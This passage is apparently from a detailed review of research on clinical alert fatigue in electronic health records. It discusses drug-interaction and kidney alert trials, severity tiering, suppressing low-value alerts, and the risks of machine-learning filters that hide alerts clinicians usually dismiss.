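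The same group then tested a narrower alert, described in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*. It appeared only if a patient with acute kidney injury had an active prescription for one of several classes of medicine. It named the medicine and prompted the clinician to consider whether the patient needed it. The alert appeared when the clinician opened the order screen, at most once a day per clinician. This avoids two of the junior doctors' complaints, that alerts keep repeating and that they appear while the doctor is doing something else.

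Other trials and cohorts found somewhat better results for kidney alerts. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Patients whose clinicians got alerts were no less likely to die, but their kidney injury was less likely to worsen, and they took fewer anti-inflammatory painkillers afterwards. They also had more dialysis, which could mean that clinicians recognised serious cases sooner or treated some patients unnecessarily.

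### Reviews of prescribing and patient outcomes

Alerts improve prescribing more often than these trials might suggest. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 69 studies of alerts that appeared while clinicians were prescribing. Prescribing improved in 8 of the 13 randomised trials (62%) and 50 of the 56 before-and-after studies (89%).

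The lower figure is probably the better guide. Only 12 of the 56 before-and-after studies accounted for seasonal changes, and a hospital that introduces an alert may also be tackling the same problem in other ways. The trials had weaknesses too, as only two of the 13 clearly concealed which group the next participant would join. A count of successes also gives a tiny improvement the same weight as a large one, and Bell and colleagues warn that researchers may have left some failures unpublished.

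Interaction alerts did worse than most other types. They improved prescribing in 5 of the 10 studies where Bell and colleagues could isolate their effect, compared with 9 of 11 for alerts based on laboratory results. Their record may be even worse, because the review appears to have left out Strom and colleagues' unsuccessful trial of the alert that required a response.

Only three of the 13 trials reported patient outcomes. One was the trial of the near hard stop. The others were a Dutch trial in intensive care, where patients had shorter stays, and a Canadian trial in primary care, where they had a lower risk of injury. Bell and colleagues also cite a less favourable 2017 review, in which prescribing improved in 53% of studies and patient outcomes improved in neither of the two studies that reported them.

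*Design and implementation of Electronic Health Record Computerised Decision Support System (CDSS) trials*, a 2024 preprint by Chen, Wilson and colleagues, looked beyond prescribing and reviewed 106 randomised trials. Of these, 65 had a positive main result, but only 46 included a measure of patients' health in their main outcome. The review cites a 2020 meta-analysis in which decision support improved care by an average of 6 percentage points. Alerts may be less effective when they are meant to stop clinicians from doing something. In *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care*, only 12 of 28 studies of alerts against unnecessary tests and treatments had favourable results.

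The review of 106 trials also shows that few of them examined alert fatigue. Only six trials mentioned whether the hospital or clinic already used other decision support, and only 14 of the 96 trials of alerts measured fatigue in any way. None recorded whether the alert appeared while the clinician was working on the matter it concerned. It is therefore hard to tell whether an alert failed because of its own flaws or because the clinician had already seen many others that day.

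### What a trial of one alert can't measure

Even a successful trial of a new alert leaves out some of its possible harm, because an extra interruption may make clinicians respond less to other alerts. Suppose a hospital's clinicians act on 300 of the 1,000 valid alerts they see each year. The hospital adds an alert that leads to 20 more needed changes in care, but the extra interruptions reduce the response to the old alerts by a tenth, from 300 to 270. A trial of the new alert would record the 20 added changes but not the 30 lost ones. If all the changes matter equally, patients are worse off by 10 changes.

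The people who propose an alert also have little reason to look for this harm. The kidney specialists get the credit if their alert works, while the harm is spread over warnings about allergies, infections and drug doses. A hospital could add twenty alerts this way, each supported by a successful trial, and end up with worse care.

The kidney trial's software generated 226,316 alerts over 21 months, or about 38 per patient, including the silent ones it logged for the usual-care group. But the trial could not have detected whether the pop-ups made clinicians less attentive to other alerts, because the same clinicians treated patients in both groups. Any loss of attention would have harmed both groups equally, so the comparison would show no difference. Wilson and colleagues found that the alert's effect on outcomes stayed the same over time, but this is weak evidence about fatigue, because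 the alert had no overall benefit that fatigue could have reduced.

Because Strom's team randomised clinicians, researchers could in principle compare how the two groups respond to other alerts. But there were only 194 near hard stops among roughly 1,000 clinicians over six months, or about one for every five, which is far too few to tire anyone. The trial therefore can't show what would happen if a hospital blocked fifty drug combinations in the same way. Clinicians might learn the quickest way past each block, and pharmacists might get too many calls to consider each one properly. These risks are one argument for reserving hard stops for the most serious interactions.

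### A trial that could measure it

Researchers need to vary the total number of alerts to measure how much each one reduces the effect of the others. *A randomized trial of the effectiveness of on-demand versus computer-triggered drug decision support* came fairly close. It assigned 28 primary care physicians to drug alerts that appeared either automatically or only on request, and followed 3,449 patients for six months. But physicians with on-demand alerts see fewer warnings and also choose when to see them, so it would be hard to separate the effects of these two differences.

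*The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2019) sets out the plan for the Dutch intensive care trial, in which nine units switched in random order to alerts about high-risk drug combinations only. The trial changed the full set of interaction alerts, and each unit switched as a whole, so colleagues in the same unit used the same system. However, four units had no interaction alerts before, so the switch increased their alert load and presumably reduced it in the other five. The main outcome, how often patients received high-risk combinations, also can't show whether clinicians became more attentive to other kinds of alert.

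A better test would randomly assign wards to keep all their alerts or to lose those that reviewers considered least useful. Both groups would keep the same set of important alerts, and the main outcome would be the share of valid alerts in that set that clinicians acted on. Reviewers who didn't know which group a ward was in would judge from the charts whether each alert was valid, including alerts that clinicians followed. If clinicians on the wards with fewer alerts acted on a larger share, the difference would directly measure how much the extra alerts had reduced responses to valid ones.

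Such a trial would be large. Suppose clinicians act on 40% of valid alerts under the full load and 50% under the lighter one. If every response were independent, researchers would need about 385 valid alerts per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But clinicians on the same ward tend to behave alike, and researchers allow for this by multiplying the sample by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of valid alerts per ward and ρ is the correlation between responses on the same ward. With 40 valid alerts per ward and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is about 3, and each group needs some 1,140 valid alerts from 29 wards. If only one alert in ten is valid, reviewers would have to judge nearly 23,000 alerts. At the Leuven pharmacists' pace of 23 a day, that would take about a thousand working days, so it would help to choose alerts that are valid more often.

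The trial should also run for at least a year. At UCLA, the response to the depression alert declined over many months, and Chen, Wilson and colleagues quote a study in which clinicians largely stopped using a diabetes tool within a year of their incentives ending. Researchers could then switch the heavily loaded wards to the lighter set of alerts. If responses recovered quickly, that would suggest overload, while a slow recovery would fit distrust or desensitisation better.

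They would also have to count injuries from medicines on every ward, including those that a removed alert might have prevented. Removing the wrong alerts could leave patients worse off, even if clinicians paid more attention to the remaining ones.

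## Ranking alerts by severity

A hospital that is afraid to remove alerts can keep them all but tier them, displaying them differently according to severity so that only the most severe interrupt clinicians. Tiering is meant to save clinicians' attention for the alerts that matter most. The main evidence that it works comes from comparing hospitals and software systems, not from randomised trials.

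### From severity to form

To tier alerts, a committee grades each interaction by the harm it can do, then assigns each grade a form of alert. The Boston network in the opening example used three levels. The examples in the table come from *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Wright, Aaron and colleagues, 2018).

| Level | Example | Danger | What the prescriber must do |
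|---|---|---|---|
| 1: hard stop | Phenelzine (an antidepressant) with dextroamphetamine (a stimulant) | A sudden, dangerous rise in blood pressure | Give up one of the drugs |
| 2: interruptive alert | Clarithromycin (an antibiotic) with digoxin (a heart drug) | Digoxin poisoning | Cancel one of the drugs or give a reason for keeping both |
| 3: passive notice | Warfarin with simvastatin (a cholesterol drug) | Slower blood clotting | Nothing |

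*Presenting Drug Drug Interaction Alerts to Clinicians According to Severity Level* (Paterno, 2006) reports that from 1996, Brigham and Women's, one of the network's hospitals, made clinicians respond to every interaction alert but let them override any alert by typing a reason. The network introduced tiers in 2001 without changing the list of interactions. In a year of data from 31 of its primary care practices, 0.4% of the 16,603 alerts were Level 1, 22.7% were Level 2 and 76.9% were Level 3. Tiering therefore spared these clinicians about three-quarters of the interruptions while still showing them every interaction.

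Passive notices may have little effect, though. Paterno did not measure whether anyone acted on the Level 3 notices. Patient Safety Solutions' *Overriding Alerts…Like Surfin' the Web* (2009) describes a study by Lo and colleagues in which passive reminders to order baseline blood tests did not lead clinicians to order more of them. If that is typical, making an alert passive loses most of its benefit, and a committee should be almost as careful about that as about removing the alert.

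### Two hospitals with the same interactions

*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) is the best-known evidence for tiering. The study compared alerts from February 2004 to February 2005 at two academic hospitals that used the same interaction-checking service. Only one hospital displayed its alerts in tiers.

| | Hospital with tiers | Hospital without tiers |
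|---|---|---|
| Alerts analysed | 31,876 | 39,474 |
| Most severe alerts accepted | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe alerts accepted | 29% | 10% |
| All alerts accepted | 29% | 10% |

The 100% acceptance figure doesn't measure attention, because the most severe alerts were hard stops. Every one counted as accepted, even if the block delayed a drug that the patient needed, as in the warfarin trial. These alerts were also rare. According to Patient Safety Solutions, they made up 0.2% of the total, which would be only 60 to 80 a year at each hospital.

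The moderately severe alerts are a better test, because clinicians at both hospitals could override them. Overriding was probably a little easier with tiers, since the tiered software offered a list of reasons while the older version made clinicians type one. Even so, clinicians at the tiered hospital accepted nearly three times as large a share. (Patient Safety Solutions says that the untiered hospital did not interrupt clinicians at all, which would make the comparison much less useful, but Paterno describes its alerts as requiring an answer.)

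Still, comparing two hospitals can't show how much of the difference was due to tiering. Paterno and colleagues had no data from before the tiered hospital introduced its tiers, so its clinicians may already have been accepting more alerts. The hospitals may also have differed in their patients, training or ordering software. The sample of 71,350 alerts makes each hospital's acceptance rate precise but doesn't explain why the rates differ.

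Tiering also reduced the number of interruptions, made severe alerts look different and blocked some orders, all at the same time. The results slide, *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, attributes the higher acceptance of moderate alerts to less fatigue from fewer interruptions. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it.

### A hospital that gave up its tiers

Wright and colleagues studied the reverse change. On 31 May 2015, the outpatient clinics of Brigham and Women's replaced the network's tiered software with a commercial system from Epic. This system also sorted interactions into three tiers, but they differed only in colour, icon and label. All three interrupted the prescriber, and none blocked an order. The new system also used a much larger commercial database of interactions.

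Interruptive interaction alerts rose from about 2 to 11 per 100 orders. Acceptance fell from 100% to 8.4% for Level 1 alerts and from 29.3% to 7.5% for Level 2 alerts. Some of this fall must be due to the new database, which added many less important interactions, so Wright and colleagues also compared drug pairs that triggered alerts in both systems. The table shows some of these pairs.

| Drug pair | Accepted, tiered system | Accepted, new system |
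|---|---|---|
| Ciprofloxacin and tizanidine (Level 1) | 56 of 56 (100%) | 8 of 37 (22%) |
| Amlodipine and simvastatin (Level 2) | 125 of 608 (21%) | 139 of 2,391 (6%) |
| Citalopram and omeprazole (Level 2) | 212 of 716 (30%) | 158 of 1,773 (9%) |
| Ciprofloxacin and warfarin (Level 2) | 133 of 419 (32%) | 61 of 341 (18%) |

The percentage of alerts that clinicians accepted fell for every pair, but the number accepted did not always fall. For amlodipine and simvastatin, clinicians accepted slightly more alerts than before. The percentage fell because the new system produced four times as many alerts for nearly the same number of orders. It may have been repeating alerts that clinicians had already considered. That can't explain the result for ciprofloxacin and warfarin, where there were fewer alerts than before and clinicians accepted less than half as many.

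The greater number of alerts explains only part of the decline. When the hospital later stopped showing Level 3 alerts automatically, the number of interaction alerts halved, but acceptance of Level 2 alerts rose by only 2.3 percentage points, about a tenth of the earlier drop. However, clinicians who had stopped trusting the alerts may have needed more time to regain that trust.

The new system also differed in other ways. The old one showed an alert as soon as the prescriber selected a drug, while the new one waited until she signed her orders, when she had done more work on them and might be less willing to change them. It could also show several alerts together and let her override them all with one click, without giving a reason. Any of these changes could have reduced acceptance of alerts even if the hospital had kept its tiers.

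Wright and colleagues believe the loss of tiers probably mattered most. They rely partly on an earlier study by Paterno and colleagues, whose acceptance figures come from two different hospitals in the same year. Wright and colleagues mistakenly describe these figures as a rise, from 34% to 100% and from 10% to 29%, after one system added tiers. The two studies point in the same direction, but neither isolated the effect of tiering or checked whether the accepted alerts were valid.

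### Deciding what is severe

Tiering can only work as well as the grades behind it. For *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*, Phansalkar and colleagues reviewed 20 years of research and consulted a panel that included database suppliers, academic hospitals and the US drug regulator. The panel settled on five criteria:

- **Severity:** how badly the interaction could harm the patient, and whether the suggested action would prevent it.
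- **Probability:** how likely the harm is, given the dose, the timing and how long the patient takes the drugs.
- **Clinical implications:** how much work it takes to manage the interaction, and whether clinicians know how.
- **Patient characteristics:** age, sex, other illnesses, other medicines, and habits such as smoking and drinking.
- **Evidence:** how much research supports the interaction, how good it is and whether there is a plausible mechanism.

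The panellists considered probability as important as severity, but harder to judge without knowing the patient. The database suppliers don't know the patient, so they have to grade each interaction for a generic patient. One panellist also argued that an interaction should count as more severe if one of the drugs has an easy alternative, because there is less reason to accept the risk.

The same research produced a short list of interactions that should always trigger an alert. InformationWeek's *Medication Alert Fatigue Is Curable* reports that the list has 15 entries, drawn from the Boston network's database, commercial databases and published research. Many entries cover whole classes of drugs, so the list applies to far more than 15 pairs.

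A companion study looked for drug interaction alerts that need not interrupt prescribers. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Study: Many EHR drug alerts need not be intrusive*, the researchers examined 4,077 drug pairs that had caused 158,794 alerts in six months, identified the alerts that prescribers overrode most often, and considered which of these a system could show passively. A high override rate is a reasonable way to find candidates, but it doesn't show that an alert is unimportant, as the Leuven alert about two anticoagulants illustrates.

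Commercial databases disagree about severity as well as about which interactions to include. In *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) entered 130 prescriptions from a hospital in the United Arab Emirates into Micromedex, Lexicomp and Drugs.com. All the patients took an anticoagulant, but the comparison covered interactions between any of their medicines. Together, the three databases identified 1,143 interacting pairs, of which 70% appeared in only one database and 9% (107 pairs) appeared in all three.

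Even for those 107 pairs, the three databases gave the same severity for only 39. Kappa for severity was 0.16. For example, Micromedex rated the interaction between the cholesterol drug atorvastatin and the anticoagulant dabigatran as major and advised against combining them, while the other two rated it as minor and recommended no action. Micromedex rated 65 of the pairs as major, Drugs.com 24 and Lexicomp 17. A hospital that interrupts prescribers only for major interactions would therefore interrupt them for nearly four times as many of these pairs with Micromedex as with Lexicomp.

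Shareef and colleagues had to convert each database's terms to a common scale, which may have created some of this disagreement. They also didn't check which database best predicted injuries. But a prescriber who moves between hospitals with different databases could reasonably conclude that "major" doesn't mean much.

### Wording, timing and audience

A severity label alone also seems to have little effect on whether clinicians accept an alert. In the Epic system at Brigham and Women's, where the tiers differed only in colour, icon and label, clinicians accepted 8.4% of the most severe alerts and 7.5% of the moderate ones. Patient Safety Solutions reports that Isaac and colleagues found a similar result in an outpatient prescribing system, where clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than milder ones.

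Some alerts don't show severity clearly. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes software at a Baltimore hospital that could put allergy, duplicate-drug and interaction alerts in one window, all in the same font and colour. The interaction alert named only the categories of the two drugs. Prescribers had to click a "Details" button to see which drugs they were or how severe the interaction was. Even after the hospital limited interaction alerts to severe ones, prescribers accepted only 3.9% of those that appeared alone. The study recommends that an alert name both drugs, the possible harm, its seriousness and what to do about it.

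*Drug interaction alerts in software* surveyed 191 Australian general practitioners and 138 pharmacists, who considered severity, clinical effects and management advice the most useful parts of an alert. Only about one in five of those invited replied, so the survey may overrepresent people with strong views about alerts.

Poor wording can also produce misleading answers. Paterno found 27 cases in which prescribers overrode an alert about tramadol (a painkiller) and cyclobenzaprine (a muscle relaxant), saying they would adjust the dose as recommended. But when she reproduced the alert with a simulated patient, it didn't recommend a dose. The prescribers may have meant to lower the dose anyway, or just picked a convenient answer.

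Another way to reduce interruptions is to send an alert to the person best placed to act on it. Quinolone antibiotics, for example, are absorbed less well if a patient takes them at the same time as minerals such as calcium. In a hospital, the nurse who gives the medicines can solve this by separating the doses. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* suggests showing alerts about timing only to nurses, though it notes that database suppliers find this hard to arrange.

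Pharmacists are another option, since they know more about interactions than most prescribers, and doctors in Leuven took most of their advice. But pharmacists also get too many alerts. In *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)*, Alshehri and Alanazi (2023) surveyed 106 hospital pharmacists, and 71% said that alerts about dangerous combinations looked like those about mild ones. About 88% agreed that important alerts are ignored because there are so many. Sending pharmacists the prescribers' alerts too could therefore just move the fatigue from one group to another.

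### When too much goes into the top tier

The main objection to tiering is that too many alerts end up in the top tier for it to mean much. Committees have an incentive to let this happen, because members can justify moving an interaction up a tier by pointing to a patient who might die, but may be blamed for the next injury if they move it down. Findings from two studies fit this pattern. Most of the "very severe" alerts that Van De Sijpe and colleagues studied in Leuven were overridden, and every alert in Biady and colleagues' interviews was labelled "major".

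The Boston tiers also changed over time. Six drug pairs appear both in Paterno's list of frequent alerts from 2004–05 and in Wright and colleagues' list from 2014–15. Three had moved up a level and three had stayed the same. Warfarin with either levofloxacin or ciprofloxacin, for example, went from a passive notice to an interruptive alert. New evidence may have justified all three moves. The later list leaves out passive notices (Level 3), so it couldn't include any pair that had moved down to that level.

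Over the same period, clinicians' acceptance of Level 2 alerts fell from 46% in 2004–05 to about 40% in the data that Slight and colleagues published in 2013, and to 29% in 2014–15. A changing mix of drugs doesn't fully explain this, because acceptance also fell for drug pairs that stayed at the same level. For tramadol and cyclobenzaprine it fell from 63% to 36%, and for tamsulosin (a prostate drug) and sildenafil from 43% to 16%. The studies covered different sets of clinics, and more patients may have already taken these combinations safely by the later study, but tiers alone don't seem to have kept clinicians responsive.

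Hospitals can counter this by regularly lowering alerts' severity ratings as well as raising them. *Reduction of clinical support warnings through recategorization of severity levels* (Parke, Santiago and colleagues, 2015) describes an expert panel at one medical centre that reviewed three months of interaction alerts and lowered the severity of 99 of the 201 most frequent. The panel judged that nearly half of these alerts were graded too high, which supports the objection but also shows that a hospital can correct the problem.

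In Leuven, alerts in the same top tier differed greatly in how often they were valid, so regrading would not have been enough. Pharmacists advised a change about 14 times as often after an override of the alert about valproic acid and carbapenems as after an override of the alert about two anticoagulants. If the two harms were equally bad and the same ratio applied to all alerts, not only overridden ones, an interruption about valproic acid would prevent about 14 times as much harm on average. It would therefore make more sense to rank alerts by the harm they are likely to prevent, which depends on both severity and positive predictive value. The anticoagulant alert could then keep its top rank if the software showed it only when the patient was due to take the two drugs together.

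Phansalkar's panel warned that a hospital that customises its drug-interaction alerts may have to review them again each time the supplier updates the database, and that not every hospital can spare the staff to do this.

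## Removing low-value alerts

A hospital can stop showing a poor alert instead of moving it to a lower tier. This is called suppression. The hospital can switch a rule off for everyone or hide a single alert, for example because the patient's latest blood test is normal. Many hospitals have cut their alerts this way, but it is much less clear whether their clinicians then catch more errors, because a large cut usually removes some valid alerts too.

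### How much attention has to improve

Suppose a hospital's software produces 1,000 alerts, of which 150 are valid, and clinicians heed 100 of the valid ones (67%). The hospital removes 600 alerts, 15 of them valid. The remaining 400 alerts include 135 valid ones, so positive predictive value rises from 15% to 34%. But if clinicians still heed 67% of valid alerts, they catch 90 errors, 10 fewer than before. To catch more errors than before, they have to heed more than 74% of the remaining valid alerts.

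In general, if clinicians used to heed a share r of valid alerts and the hospital removes a share s of them, the new share must be greater than

r ÷ (1 − s)

| Valid alerts removed, out of 150 | Valid alerts left | Response needed to catch 100 errors again |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 67% |
| 15 | 135 | 74% |
| 30 | 120 | 83% |
| 45 | 105 | 95% |
| 50 | 100 | 100% |

The number of invalid alerts removed doesn't appear in the formula, so it matters only if clinicians give the remaining alerts more attention. If the hospital removes more than a third of its valid alerts, no improvement in attention can make up for the loss.

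The calculation covers only caught errors and treats them as equally serious. At about five seconds per alert, removing 600 also saves clinicians 50 minutes. It also spares some patients harm from doctors following bad advice. A hospital might reasonably accept a few more missed errors in exchange, if they were minor.

The acceptance rate is a poor measure of whether removing alerts has helped. If clinicians follow only valid alerts, they accept 100 of the original 1,000, or 10%. If their attention doesn't change after the removal, they accept 90 of the remaining 400, or 22.5%. The acceptance rate more than doubles even though they catch 10 fewer errors.

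### Switching rules off

Hospitals usually have a committee decide which alerts to remove. *Optimizing clinical decision support alerts in electronic medical records* (Van Dort, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) found eight papers from 2010 to 2020 on how hospitals choose and refine alerts, and all eight described a committee drawn from several professions. Five of the six papers that evaluated the changes reported fewer alerts, though hospitals whose efforts failed may have been less likely to publish. The changes differed too much between hospitals for the review to determine which strategies worked best.

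*Reducing Interruptive Alert Burden Using Quality Improvement Methodology* (Chaparro, Hussain and colleagues, 2020) describes one such effort at Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio. The hospital had nearly 170 interruptive alerts aimed at doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, but 25 of them caused 90% of the interruptions. The team concentrated on those 25. Between early 2018 and October of that year, interruptions fell from 7,250 to 4,400 a week (39%), even though the hospital added several new alerts. Interruptions per hour that clinicians were logged in also fell by more than 35%, so a drop in workload doesn't explain the result.

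One of the 25 alerts prompted clinicians to review the tobacco history of patients aged 13 or over. The team switched it off, and clinicians recorded a review as often as before. This is better evidence of low value than a low acceptance rate, because the team measured the care that the alert was supposed to prompt. It doesn't show whether anyone talked to the patients about smoking.

Other alerts were reaching the wrong people. The software classes radiologists and pathologists as physicians, and they often open patients' charts, so they got alerts they couldn't act on. Emergency doctors got an alert meant for inpatient staff if they opened a patient's chart after the patient had been admitted. Nearly half the firings of another alert went to a few doctors in one specialty, because it conflicted with the way they worked. Corrections like these remove almost no valid alerts, so they are worth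 making even if attention improves only slightly. The review also found an alert that was meant for all prescribers but left out fellows (doctors training in a specialty).

The team changed many alerts at once, often in several ways, so Chaparro and colleagues can't say which changes contributed most. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a similar effort at the Mayo Clinic, where a small team met every two weeks to look for faults in the inpatient alerts that clinicians were overriding.

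### Using the patient's own data

Some alerts are worth showing for a few patients and pointless for the rest, so switching off the whole rule would be a mistake. For example, taking two blood-pressure drugs that both raise potassium is dangerous mainly for patients whose potassium is already high or whose kidneys can't clear it. A basic rule warns about every patient who gets both drugs. A filter would check the latest potassium and kidney tests first, and show the alert only if a result was abnormal or there was no recent test. Treating a missing result as normal would hide the alert for patients whose potassium or kidney function is unknown.

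Riedmann, Jung and colleagues (2011), in *Development of a context model to prioritize drug safety alerts*, looked for information that such filters could use. They found 20 factors in 33 articles and interviews with five experts. Four of the experts named the patient's clinical status, which includes laboratory results. Another factor was the probability of harm. For example, a hospital might show a bleeding alert only if the patient's risk of internal bleeding was above 5%.

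At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, an alert against giving pregnant women anti-inflammatory painkillers also appeared on the postpartum ward, where patients had already given birth. The hospital excluded that ward from the alert in August 2020. In *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) estimate that changes of this kind would have cut the number of times the alert fired over two years by 21%, from 2,196 to 1,734.

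According to HealthDay (2019), a team at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital sorted drug interaction alerts by drug class and measured how valuable clinicians thought the alerts were. The team then suppressed some alerts and made others depend on the patient's circumstances. *Optimizing Hospital Electronic Prescribing Systems*, a review, reports that interruptive interaction alerts fell by 40%.

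Filters could probably remove far more than that in Leuven. Of the 38,409 alerts that Van De Sijpe and colleagues studied, 82% were about either two anticoagulants or two drugs that prolong the QT interval. For the anticoagulants, the software could check whether the patient was due to take both drugs at the same time. A filter for the QT alerts is harder to build. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides of these alerts could look for a QT reading taken while the patient was on both drugs, but a filter would have to decide before the patient had taken the second drug, when a normal reading is less reassuring. The software could instead wait a few days and show the alert only if the new reading was abnormal or nobody had taken one.

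Allergy alerts can be reduced in a similar way. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes a database that uses earlier doses to record which drugs a patient has tolerated despite a listed allergy. But a patient may have had no reaction only because a nurse gave an antihistamine with the drug, so the software needs to check other orders, and ideally the clinical notes, before it hides the alert.

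### Blocking repeats

A hospital can also keep an alert but limit how often it appears. Riedmann and colleagues suggest showing it to a doctor only once a day, or never twice for the same patient. At Nationwide Children's, one alert appeared several hundred times for a single patient because the doctors who kept closing it had no way of knowing that it would stop only after a nurse had completed certain documentation.

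The same hospital had an alert reminding doctors to sign a patient's admission orders, which regulations required within 24 hours. The team blocked the alert for an hour after each appearance and let consulting physicians dismiss it permanently. The share of orders signed on time then fell slightly, so some of the repeated alerts may have been useful. However, the team had also redesigned the alert, which could have contributed to the fall.

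The figures from the New York health centres give a rough estimate of this trade-off. About a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders were repeats for the same patient in the same year, so blocking repeats would have removed roughly 250 of every 1,000 reminders. But clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time accepted about 12% of its later appearances. At that rate, the 250 blocked reminders would have included about 30 of the 190 that clinicians accepted. Some of those 30 would only have been delayed until the next year, but even a delay could matter for a vaccination or an overdue test.

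A block on repeat alerts should therefore end when the patient's situation changes. If a doctor dismisses a kidney warning on Monday and the patient's kidney function halves by Wednesday, the warning should appear again because it now reflects new information. Hospitals also have to decide whether one doctor's dismissal should hide the alert from her colleagues, who may know something she didn't.

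### Models that predict dismissal

A committee can consider only a limited number of combinations of patient, clinician and setting, but a machine-learning model can search millions of past alerts for those that clinicians nearly always dismiss. The hospital can then hide similar alerts. In earlier work, Liu's group built a model that could have hidden 294,871 medication alerts, or 54.1% of those in its test data. Clinicians had accepted only 430 of these 294,871 alerts, or 0.9% of all the alerts they accepted.

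That model did not show why it hid an alert, so its choices were hard to check or turn into ordinary alert rules. In the 2024 study, Liu and colleagues therefore used models to generate readable rules, such as one that clinicians rarely accept a breast cancer screening reminder for a patient in a hospice. They used 2,991,823 alerts of 139 types from 2019 and 2020, with 2,689 pieces of information about each alert. Given one accepted alert and one dismissed alert, the best model would rate the accepted one as more likely to be accepted about 92% of the time.

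The researchers kept 1,727 candidate rules for hiding alerts, each covering situations in which clinicians had dismissed more than 98% of the alerts. They checked whether the hospital had since made the same changes, and asked clinicians about rules it had not adopted. They judged 96 of the rules helpful. Together, these would have removed 278,807 alerts (9.3%).

Two administrative alerts account for 92% of that reduction. One prompted staff to confirm that a patient in transit had reached a bed, and the other notified them that nobody had finished reviewing a new patient's home medicines. The study is therefore good evidence that such a model can find unnecessary interruptions, but much weaker evidence about how safely it could remove drug warnings.

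The study's most useful result may be that people find these problems slowly. Vanderbilt already held monthly meetings about alerts and had run a six-month campaign with 28 clinicians to improve them. Yet by 2021 it had made only 62% of the helpful changes. It made another 16% after 2022, and human reviewers missed the rest. A hospital with fewer staff might benefit more from the study's method.

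Liu and colleagues also predict that acceptance rates for the alerts concerned would rise by an average of 17% in relative terms. But they assume that clinicians would respond to the remaining alerts as before, so the rate rises only because there are fewer alerts, as in the invented hospital.

### When a filter learns to ignore valid alerts

A model trained on overrides predicts what clinicians will do, not what they should do. For any group of similar alerts, the share that clinicians accept is

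(share valid × share of valid alerts accepted) + (share invalid × share of invalid alerts accepted)

A low acceptance rate may mean that few of the alerts are valid or that clinicians are ignoring the valid ones. Suppose 15% of one type of alert are valid, but tired clinicians accept only a tenth of the valid ones. Only 3% of another type are valid, but clinicians accept nine-tenths of the valid ones. If clinicians accept no invalid alerts, the acceptance rates are 1.5% and 2.7%. A filter that hides alerts with low acceptance rates would hide the first type before the second, even though the first type is valid five times as often.

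The Leuven data contain a real case of this kind, since pharmacists there reviewed many of the overrides.

| Alert | Alerts that prescribers overrode | Reviewed overrides after which pharmacists advised a change |
|---|---|---|
| A factor Xa inhibitor (a newer anticoagulant) with another anticoagulant | 92.4% | 1.1% |
| A drug that the liver enzyme CYP3A4 breaks down, with a drug that speeds up the enzyme | 92.4% | 17.8% |
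| A statin with an azole antifungal | 94.5% | 8.1% |

A filter using only these override rates would treat the first two alerts alike and hide the third before either of them. But pharmacists found a problem 16 times as often after an override of the second alert as after an override of the first. They reviewed only 107 overrides of the second alert, so its exact figure is uncertain, but a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Adding patient data to the model would help only where clinicians respond differently to valid and invalid alerts.

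The same problem may make the earlier model's error rate look better than it is. The 430 alerts counted as missed are those that clinicians accepted. If clinicians had been wrong to override even 3% of the other hidden alerts, the filter would also have hidden about 8,800 valid alerts, and the test would have counted each one as a success.

Hiding an alert can do harm even if nobody currently heeds it. In the invented hospital, if clinicians had ignored all 15 of the valid alerts that were removed, they would still catch 100 errors afterwards. But the aim of removing alerts is to get clinicians to heed more of the valid ones, and they can't start heeding alerts they no longer see. Hiding alerts also stops new responses, so the model would have no data on whether the clinicians' judgement improved.

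One candidate rule from Liu and colleagues' method was dangerous. It would have stopped showing users logged in to a psychiatric consultation department an alert to assess patients who had screened positive for suicidal thoughts, because those users rarely accepted it. The clinicians who reviewed the rule rejected it, saying that a user's department had no bearing on whether the alert was appropriate and that the pattern might call for more training instead. Riedmann and colleagues' list of factors includes a cruder version of the same idea, hiding an alert from a doctor who has overridden it several times, which would remove the most warnings from the doctors with the worst alert fatigue.

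### What to train on instead

Having people approve each rule, as Vanderbilt did, is the simplest safeguard. It is much safer than letting a model hide alerts directly, but reviewers may miss the same problems as the colleagues whose overrides produced the rule. They also see only a short list of rules, without the patient cases behind them.

A hospital could instead train its filter on independent judgements of whether each alert was valid. The Leuven pharmacists had already judged 14,320 overrides, and similar reviews elsewhere could provide the training labels. Reviewers would also have to judge alerts that prescribers accepted and, once the filter was running, a random sample of those it had hidden. If 15 of 600 hidden alerts were valid, a random sample of 200 would contain about five of them, enough to show the hospital that the filter was hiding valid alerts.

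Another option is to use patient outcomes to decide which alerts to remove. Chazard, Boudry and colleagues (2021) tested this for warfarin and related anticoagulants in *Towards The Automated, Empirical Filtering of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*. They checked how often a supposedly interacting drug was followed by an abnormal clotting test in 4,047 hospital stays in France, Denmark and Bulgaria. None of the drugs was associated with a higher risk of an abnormal test, and starting 18 of them was associated with a lower risk.

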